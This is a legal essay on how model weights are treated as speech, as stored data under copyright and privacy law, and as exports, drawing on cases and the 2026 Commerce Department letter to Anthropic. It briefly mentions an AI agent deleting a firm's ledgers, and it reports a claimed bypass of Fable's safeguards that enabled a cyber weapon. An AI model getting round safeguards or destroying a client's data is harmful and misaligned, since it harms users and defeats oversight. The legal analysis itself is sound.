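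The claim about legibility is weaker than it looks. Rozenshtein supports it by noting that courts have avoided treating the transmission of compiled code as protected expression. But the court in *Corley* did treat compiled code as covered by the First Amendment when one programmer shares it with another. Plenty of speech is also unreadable without a machine. A film on a disc is stored as numbers, which a player turns back into the director's scenes. Running a model instead produces text that depends on the user's prompt and that the developer never composed. This lack of a finished message seems a better reason to distinguish weights from a film than their illegibility.

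### Data, listeners and scientific exchange

Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph, which people cannot read either but whose publication the First Amendment may well protect. He accepts that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, but answers that people mainly use them as instructions for a computer and seldom as a description of anything. Josh Blackman (2020), one of Defense Distributed's lawyers, argues from *Sorrell* in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the First Amendment protects data in general. The Third Circuit has now rejected that reading, but its decisions bind federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. California, where several leading AI companies are based, is in the Ninth Circuit, whose opinion in *Bernstein* is no longer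 binding.

Another objection is based on the rights of people who want to receive the weights. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects willing listeners as well as speakers, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation assert a similar interest in receiving the gun files. Rozenshtein grants that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the compiled code inside it is not itself protected. But he responds that most people use models through hosted access and do not need the weights.

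That answer is incomplete because hosted access is little help to a researcher who wants to examine the weights, or to a firm that cannot send its files to another company. The judges in *Bernstein* were also not persuaded by the argument that authors could express themselves in other ways. They observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, but that this would not justify government review of economics papers that contain them. Still, a right to receive speech depends on someone speaking. The right would be strongest if courts treated the outputs that people read as speech, because a ban on weights could then cut users off from a source of speech.

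In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency then preparing a report on open weights. The comment, which civil-society groups and academics also signed, focused mainly on scientific exchange. Rozenshtein quotes its warning that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The warning had some basis, since the judges in *Bernstein* stressed the harm that licensing did to cryptographers' work. But the licences in that case applied to the code in which cryptographers stated their ideas, whereas a control limited to weights would leave AI researchers free to publish their papers and training code. Such a control would still harm science by making some results harder to check. Restrictions on dangerous viruses also slow research,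 however, and that does not make a virus sample speech. The comment is better support for drafting controls narrowly than for concluding that the First Amendment covers every weights file.

### What coverage would allow

If courts decided that the First Amendment covers published weights, Congress could still regulate them, though the result would depend on the type of rule. A rule that applies regardless of what a model might express, such as one based on its ability to break into computer systems, would probably face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it is pursuing an important interest. The Sixth Circuit added that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural". The law in Corley's case passed this test.

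Safety rules for language models may be harder to defend. Testing whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon means examining the content of text, and Mark and Scher warn that judges may therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. They think the government could meet that test, and cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is limited because that ban covered training for named groups, while a developer who posts weights offers them to everyone. Mark and Scher expect courts to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger that people lose control of AI.

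Even if a court ruled that weights are not speech, the First Amendment would still limit how the government could regulate them. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court assumed that the data was only a commodity but still struck down the law, because the state was targeting messages it opposed. A ban on models that criticise the President would be open to the same challenge. Rozenshtein also accepts that publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation could count as expression, though the government might still win such a case.

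Whether courts would uphold a licensing system depends heavily on its procedures. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when officials decide in advance what people may publish: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* set a 90-day limit for decisions, but officials could get around it by referring an application to the President, and the rules barred judicial review. If Congress required a licence to publish weights, it could avoid both faults by setting a firm deadline and letting developers appeal to a judge.

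## Whether weights are stored data

If courts treated weights literally as compressed training data, as Rozenshtein describes them, a weights file would be a store of other people's books, songs and personal details. An author could object to every copy of the file, even if nobody prompted the model for the book. People whose details were in the training data could ask the developer to erase those details from the weights. A developer that published its weights would be distributing this material to anyone who downloaded them, and could not honour later erasure requests for copies that others had already downloaded.

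Courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs and could do the same with an infringing model, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Much depends on what the weights contain, which researchers can test.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode that passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. If the match is long and the prompt did not supply the words, the model must have drawn them from its weights. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the passage was not memorized, since another prompt might have worked.

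Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as a prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

This product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, roughly 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*.

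Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated an almost perfect copy of the whole book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that long parts of copyrighted books can also be extracted from four hosted commercial models.

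No model could hold everything it was trained on. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post about the Munich ruling described below, cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for Llama 3.1 70B, its weights can store roughly 30 gigabytes, which is a tiny fraction of its trillions of words of training data but enough for tens of thousands of novels.

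Some published figures are much less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models its researchers had trained further on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five words that appears anywhere in the book, such as "two cups on the table", pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could leak the original wording. Cooper does not dispute that the paper also found genuine matches hundreds of words long, but made the criticism public because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

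### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. In November 2025 the Munich regional court, LG München I, ruled mostly in GEMA's favour in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's words were, and it replied with recognisable lyrics without searching the web.

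OpenAI argued that users can provoke a model into producing the song lyrics, and submitted a riddle of thirteen questions as an example. The questions included another word for "without breath", six times six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in 2014. The answers, strung together, formed lines from the choruses of two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, whose own prompts had not led the model to the lyrics in this way.

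EU law defines reproduction to include copies in any form. The judges noted that an MP3 file is a copy of a song even though it discards part of the sound, and that some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. It was therefore enough that the weights fixed the lyrics in a reproducible form and that people could perceive them with technical help. The judges did not need to locate a lyric in the weights or explain how memorization works. OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns. The judges held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes when assembling training data, but not copies that remain in the model.

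*Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that some of the evidence was as short as a 25-word chorus, which is below the usual minimum. But a chorus recited from its title alone is much harder to attribute to chance than five words that match somewhere in a novel. The post also argues that a model's ability to reproduce a work does not mean it stores the work in a relevant sense, since memorization is spread across weights that also support general language ability. The JPEG comparison answers part of this objection, but it is imperfect because a JPEG viewer shows the same picture every time, whereas a model produces the lyrics with some probability and often with mistakes.

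A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that allegedly produced infringing images. Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "article" that is an infringing copy.

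Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a weights file could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that these weights never had. She called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the parties had agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training images.

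The two results differ mostly because the evidence differed. The Munich judges had seen the model output particular works, while both sides in London accepted that the model contained no copies of the works. The decisions are largely compatible, and the ruling on intangible articles will probably help anyone who proves in a British court that a model has memorized a photograph.

Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court, which could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In London, the judge let Getty appeal because the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. The hearing followed in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address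 all UK AI copyright questions* announced it the same week.

Getty argues on appeal that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, whether or not its weights store anything. If the Court of Appeal agrees, the legal status of weights in the UK will depend on how the developer made them.

LG München I (2026) ruled for GEMA again in July, against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno trained the model in the United States, but servers in Germany held copies to serve users there. The court ordered Suno to stop storing six pieces of music in Germany as model parameters. The evidence was less clear than in the OpenAI case, because GEMA's side entered the full lyrics of each song along with its title and style, repeated one prompt 176 times, and selected the most striking results. But the claim was about the music, and the prompts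 contained no melody.

Complying with such orders is difficult. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters, licences or retraining. A filter would stop a chatbot from reproducing a lyric, but it would leave the copy in the weights, and the Munich judges treated that copy as a separate infringement. Unless a higher court disagrees, the developer needs a licence, a new model or servers outside Germany.

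### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people and gives them, in some circumstances, a right to have it erased. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. Training breaks names and sentences into tokens and keeps mathematical relationships between them, which in the authority's view no longer refer to anyone. On this view, people could demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model, and a company could lawfully use a model even if its training had broken data protection law.

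The argument about tokens would also imply that models can't store *Harry Potter*, which goes through training as tokens too, yet Llama 3.1 70B can still reproduce it. The Hamburg authority considered extraction attacks but doubted that they made people identifiable, partly because of the effort involved. That may be true for some models and attacks but not others.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took the case-by-case approach in *Opinion 28/2024* that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from it directly or obtain the data through prompts, even unintentionally, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. If a model fails this test and its developer trained it unlawfully,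 later use may be unlawful too, and an authority could order the developer to erase the model.

The Board's test resembles the inquiry in Munich, but methods designed for books work poorly on personal data. A home address may be only ten tokens long, so a 50-token minimum would miss it. A model can also learn a fact about someone from several sources that word it differently, so there is no single passage to match. And a correct guess looks the same as a memorized fact, for instance when a model infers someone's approximate age from their first name.

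In 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, made the Board's test more practical by advising developers who consider their models anonymous to run extraction attacks on them and document the results. When someone requests erasure and retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters instead. This is more lenient than the Munich court's position on lyrics.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether coded data is personal can depend on whether the holder can identify the people concerned. By the same reasoning, a weights file might be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, although the case was not about AI. Open weights are harder to treat as anonymous on this basis, because anyone can obtain the file and try to extract personal data from it.

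### Owning the numbers

Developers have a different reason to want weights classed as data, which is to own them. Under the EU's Directive 96/9, someone who invests substantially in a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are systematically or methodically arranged and individually accessible.

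Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify. Software can look up any number in the file, and the Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly, accepting in *Verlag Esterbauer* that a topographical map can be one.

However, being able to look up a weight does not make it independent. In *OPAP*, the Court explained that materials are independent if people can separate them without affecting their informative or other value. A cyclist can still use one point taken from a map to find a bridge, but one weight, such as 0.0137, is useless without the rest of the network. The table that assigns a list of numbers to each token is a better candidate because engineers can reuse it in other models, but each row is useful mainly in relation to the other rows. Memorized lyrics don't make the file a database of songs either. A user may be able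 to retrieve a song's lyrics by asking for them, but nobody can simply extract them from the file, because the model also uses the same weights for other outputs.

The investment requirement is another obstacle. In *BHB v William Hill*, the Court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing materials, but not on creating them, and training creates the weights. Wolters Kluwer replies that numbers already exist in the abstract, but that argument would make the Court's distinction meaningless for any table of figures. Its other reply, that weights represent information already present in the training data, is more plausible, but a developer who made it would help anyone who claims that the weights contain their work. The right is also available only to companies and individuals based in the EU, which excludes most leading developers.

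Copyright in the weights themselves is also doubtful, because a training algorithm sets the numbers and nobody chooses them as a form of expression. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable and describe them as the "procedure" behind what a model does. A songwriter may therefore have a stronger claim to a few lines stored in the weights than the developer has to the weights as a whole. The doubt about copyright also undermines the licence conditions that developers attach to open weights. Those conditions can still bind anyone who accepted them as a contract, but someone who gets the file from a third party may not have done so. Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had yet sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code;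 It is the Weights* observes that weights are the largest investment in building a model, yet control over copying them is left to companies' terms of service.

### Contents and abilities

Treating weights as data makes sense when the complaint is about something people can extract from them, such as a lyric or a home address. It is much less useful when the concern is what a model can do. If a company trained a model entirely on licensed textbooks and programs written by its own staff, no outside author or private individual would have a claim to anything in the weights, but the model might still be able to find security flaws and write code to exploit them. A model can write malware without having memorized any, so a search for memorized passages would not reveal the danger. Similarly, removing every trace of *1984* from Llama 3.1 70B would have little effect on its ability to program.

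Rules about copying the file have a similar gap, since a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs, without copying the weights. Knowing whether the model can recite *Harry Potter* would also do little to help the accounting firm's clients find out why an agent deleted their ledgers.

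## Whether a model, or access to it, is an export

Export controls deal with abilities more directly than copyright or privacy law does. A government restricts foreign sales of a machine tool because of what the buyer could make with it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, fit best when someone ships an object, sends a file or discloses a secret to a foreigner. A hosted model, however, stays on its provider's servers while people around the world use it. So when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreigners access to two of its models, lawyers disagreed about whether Anthropic had been exporting anything.

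### What counts as an export

The regulations divide items into commodities (physical goods), software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a turbine blade. An exporter has to work out whether the item is subject to the regulations, whether the planned transfer is an export, and whether that export needs a licence.

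BIS's *Part 734* sets out the scope of the regulations. Nearly everything in the United States or of American origin is subject to them, but whether an item needs a licence depends on its destination, user and purpose, and on whether it has an entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including over the internet, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. A release occurs when an inspection reveals the technology or source code to that person, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.

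Suppose a Canadian engineer works in San Francisco for an American company. If a colleague shows her the drawings for the turbine blade, the company has made an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code", the compiled form that a machine runs, so the colleague can give her a compiled program to use at her desk. Emailing the same program to Toronto would be an export.

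The regulations mostly exempt published material. Technology and software are exempt once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination", and posting a file on a public website is enough. The exemption also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers submit for publication. Results of fundamental research are exempt too if the researchers intend to publish them.

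BIS still controls some published files that machines can run. Published encryption software stays under control unless its publisher meets certain conditions, a remnant of the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged. Printed copies of encryption code are exempt, as they were in Junger's case. Files for making a gun or its frame also stay under control if they are in a format such as G-code and ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. BIS could presumably write a similar rule for published model weights, and would then face the First Amendment questions that Bernstein and Junger raised.

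The rules apply to models roughly as follows:

| | Subject to the regulations? | Export to someone abroad | Deemed export to a foreign person in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No, once the public can download them and pass them on | None | None |
| Closed weights | Yes | Sending the file | Handing over the file or letting the person inspect it, if weights are technology |
| Hosted access | The weights are; an individual answer might be | Disputed | Disputed |

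Some open-weight models come with licences that limit who may pass the weights on. Read literally, the exemption's condition about further dissemination might exclude those models.

Sending closed weights abroad or storing them there is not an export if they are encrypted end to end, no third party has the key, and the company does not deliberately store them in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This is useful for backup copies but less so for a foreign data centre that serves customers, because the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run. Giving someone a password also requires a licence if the person sharing it knows that the password will release technology that needs one.

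### ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026

BIS has only once put model weights on the control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which 100,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach in about 12 days.

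The 4 in the code stands for computers and the E for technology, which means BIS classed weights as information, even though they are more like working software than a set of drawings. If BIS had classed them as compiled software, the deemed-export rule would not have applied, and foreign employees in the United States could have handled them without a licence.

The entry also applied to qualifying weights made abroad if the data centre that produced them relied on certain advanced chips subject to US rules. A French company that trained a large closed model on such chips might have needed American permission to send its own weights to another country. BIS expressly included foreign-made versions that someone had trained further or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory). The definition relied on how a model was made, so a developer could not have escaped it by reordering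 the hidden units. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies to be alert when certain foreign customers rented their machines to train a model of this kind.

Open weights were exempt at any size because of the general exemption for published material. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them. This is an awkward result if the aim is to keep an ability away from particular countries.

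The control never operated in practice, and its repeal took a year and a half. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional watchdog, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had to start complying with most of it on May 15. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department issued a press release saying it would not enforce the rule. The department had "announced" a rescission according to the web version of the release, but only "initiated" one according to the PDF. Commerce later told GAO that the release only began the process. On May 12, 2026, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, and BIS's published regulations still contained the provision on foreign-made weights that August. BIS formally ended the control on November 19, 2026, when it published a rule on remote access to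 chips that also removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the repeal earlier, to May 2025, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, dates it to immediately after President Trump returned to office. The difference matters for the dispute with Anthropic because a control on weights was still in the regulations in June 2026. However, the department had promised not to enforce it, and it would not have applied to customers who never received the weights.

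Closed weights have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, but they are still subject to the export regulations, so BIS can require a licence for a particular transfer.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against its use in hacking. It kept Mythos 5, a model of the same class, for a restricted group. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

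Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and none before this one had covered every foreigner in the world.

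Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

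Neither ground fits easily. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also cut off users in other countries, including Canada. The government could reply that intelligence services can evade a narrower ban by opening accounts through other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern.

The statute requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. In a letter dated June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had completed both (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need the same process as licences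 (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of letters under section 744.22, but it does not explain how the department met the conditions in section 4817.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risks and not on a phone call, but he did not publish that assessment.

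On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. S&P Global called the outcome, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, a partial reversal.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after access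 returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the department had the power it used. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release.

### A licence for the weights

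Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. He considers the weights the best fit because they are a definite item that a company can send or withhold. The Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign person direct access to weights is probably a release of technology.

Even here the government's case has a gap, because technology means information needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify one. Officials could say that the weights are needed to use the model, but they would then have to show that the model without its weights is a separate item, and little would remain except ordinary inference code. They could instead name software for breaking into computers, some forms of which the regulations already control. Fable's weights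 can help produce such software, but the same weights are also used to draft contracts and correct homework, and it is hard to say which of them are needed for hacking.

A published list entry would avoid much of this difficulty, because BIS could describe the weights themselves as the controlled technology, as it did in 4E091. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. Other developers could then check their models against the published technical threshold.

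A control on weights would have made little difference to customers. It would have applied to copies sent to data centres abroad and to foreign employees who work with the files. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time it could also make hiring foreign talent harder for American companies. The June 26 exemption dealt with this for Mythos 5, but Mayer Brown notes that it did not mention Fable 5.

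### A licence for particular answers

A model's answer leaves the provider's servers and reaches the user. If Fable wrote a working exploit for an undiscovered flaw in a hospital's software and sent it to a user in another country, the exploit would clearly have crossed a border. Rozenshtein suggests that such an answer could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

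Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment on the US Munitions List. The State Department controls technical data about that equipment under a separate set of rules. Every model produced controlled data in at least one category. The institute meant the tests as a proof of concept and did not check the instructions by manufacturing anything, so some may have been wrong.

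The exemption for published material would take many worrying answers outside export controls. If a model explains a flaw that a security company has already described on its website, the information is public, even if the model's explanation is more convenient. The exemption would not cover a new exploit, because nobody has published it. A provider would have to tell these cases apart while the model is generating the text, and may not know whether a particular detail is already on the internet.

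Licensing is also poorly suited to answers that do not exist yet, because the provider cannot describe them in an application. BIS has also said in other contexts that potential access to technology is not a release. In practice, the rule would require providers to filter answers and to apply for a licence for the few that a foreign customer legitimately needs. Legion's platform could have kept running under such a rule, unless its users were asking for controlled information.

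Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not specify which answers were dangerous or which controlled items they concerned. The government can still defend a complete ban as a precaution if the filters do not work, which is why the disagreement over the flaw in Fable's safeguards mattered so much. Blocking foreigners until Anthropic fixed the flaw would be easier to justify if users could easily obtain serious exploits, but the ban protected very little if they could obtain only what other public models already gave them.

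### A licence for any use of the model

The letter treated access itself as a release, which would make every prompt from a foreign user an export. This is the broadest of the theories and has the least support in the regulations, because a release has to reveal technology or source code. Someone who asks Fable to check a contract sees the checked contract, but not the weights, the architecture or the code.

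BIS's earlier statements support the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review quotes a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as support for the view that using software in the cloud is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

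BIS can depart from these opinions, but courts expect an American agency to acknowledge when it changes how it reads its own rules and to give reasons, especially when businesses have relied on the old reading. A private letter to one company, sent on a Friday evening, was a poor way to do that. If BIS adopted the new reading generally, it would also affect companies outside frontier AI, since any listed program that foreigners use through a browser might need a licence.

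The government's best argument is probably distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. The rival sends a large number of prompts x₁, x₂, … and records the answers y₁, y₂, …. It then adjusts its own weights θ to make those answers as likely as possible, by maximising

log P_θ(y₁ | x₁) + log P_θ(y₂ | x₂) + …

Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have done this to its models. On this argument, hosted access gradually transfers the technology.

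Harvard Law Review compares access to a hosted model with access to compiled code. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet BIS does not treat giving that program to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laborious reconstruction should not make access to a hosted model a deemed export when the user receives only answers. That user gets even less than the recipient of a compiled program, who has a copy that runs.

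The analogy to a compiled program works well for a foreign student in Ohio but is less helpful for a user in Toronto. Sending a compiled program to Toronto is an export, because the ordinary definition covers any item that leaves the country. The better reply to the government in that case is that the model has not left the country. Similarly, a restaurant that serves foreign tourists does not export its recipes, even though a determined competitor could work out many of them by ordering every dish for a year.

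The department's ban is also poorly suited to preventing distillation. Copying a model this way takes many queries, so a rule against it could limit query volume or require providers to look for suspicious patterns. Someone who asks for one recipe or one contract is not copying the model. American citizens can also distil models and publish the resulting weights.

The theory that access is a release creates a further problem for the government. If each user of Fable obtained its technology, Anthropic had arguably published that technology by offering Fable to anyone who wanted to subscribe, and published technology is exempt. Harvard Law Review mentions the exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic. The defence could fail because a provider's terms usually restrict what customers may do with the answers, and Mythos 5 was never open to everyone. But officials would still have to explain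 why use reveals enough of the model to count as a release but not as publication.

### Rules written for remote use

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to items subject to the regulations. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover hosted models. It is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 does not establish what Congress meant in 2018. If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to claim that a prompt releases the weights, but it would still need to decide which models require a licence and for whom.

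Treasury sanctions are another way to restrict remote access to models, and they already forbid some cloud services to Russia. They rest on a different statute from export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the President from restricting "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, a model's outputs arguably qualify, and Legion made this argument in its complaint. Sanctions might therefore cover remote services more easily than export controls do, but still fail if the outputs are exempt.

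BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote use, avoids the dispute over access by leaving the definition of an export alone and attaching a condition to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

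According to Morrison Foerster, BIS measures a chip's power with a score called total processing performance, and the control applies once the chips serving such customers exceed a combined score of 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share their workload as a single system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster into smaller ones on paper. The control also applies after the chips are delivered. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that first serves local hospitals may need a licence if it later rents the same machines to a Chinese AI company. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain one.

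This approach has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because a physical chip has crossed a border, and export law has long attached conditions to how a buyer uses such goods. But BIS designed the rule to make it harder for companies in those countries to train their own advanced models, not to stop someone in Shanghai from asking an American model for an exploit. The same document also removed the only list entry for American weights.

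China's draft of October 16, 2026 keeps the distinction between moving a model and using it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, but not to serve customers there from Hangzhou. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

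| | Closed weights sent abroad | Hosted use by foreigners | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations, as BIS had long read them | An export | Not an export | In force |
| Letter of June 12 | Licence for two models | Licence for two models | Withdrawn |
| Remote Access Security Act | No change | BIS could require a licence | A bill that the House passed in January |
| US rule of November 2026 | Removes the list entry | No direct control; restricts chips for certain data centres | In force since November 19 |
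| China's draft | Permission for restricted models | Not covered | A proposal |

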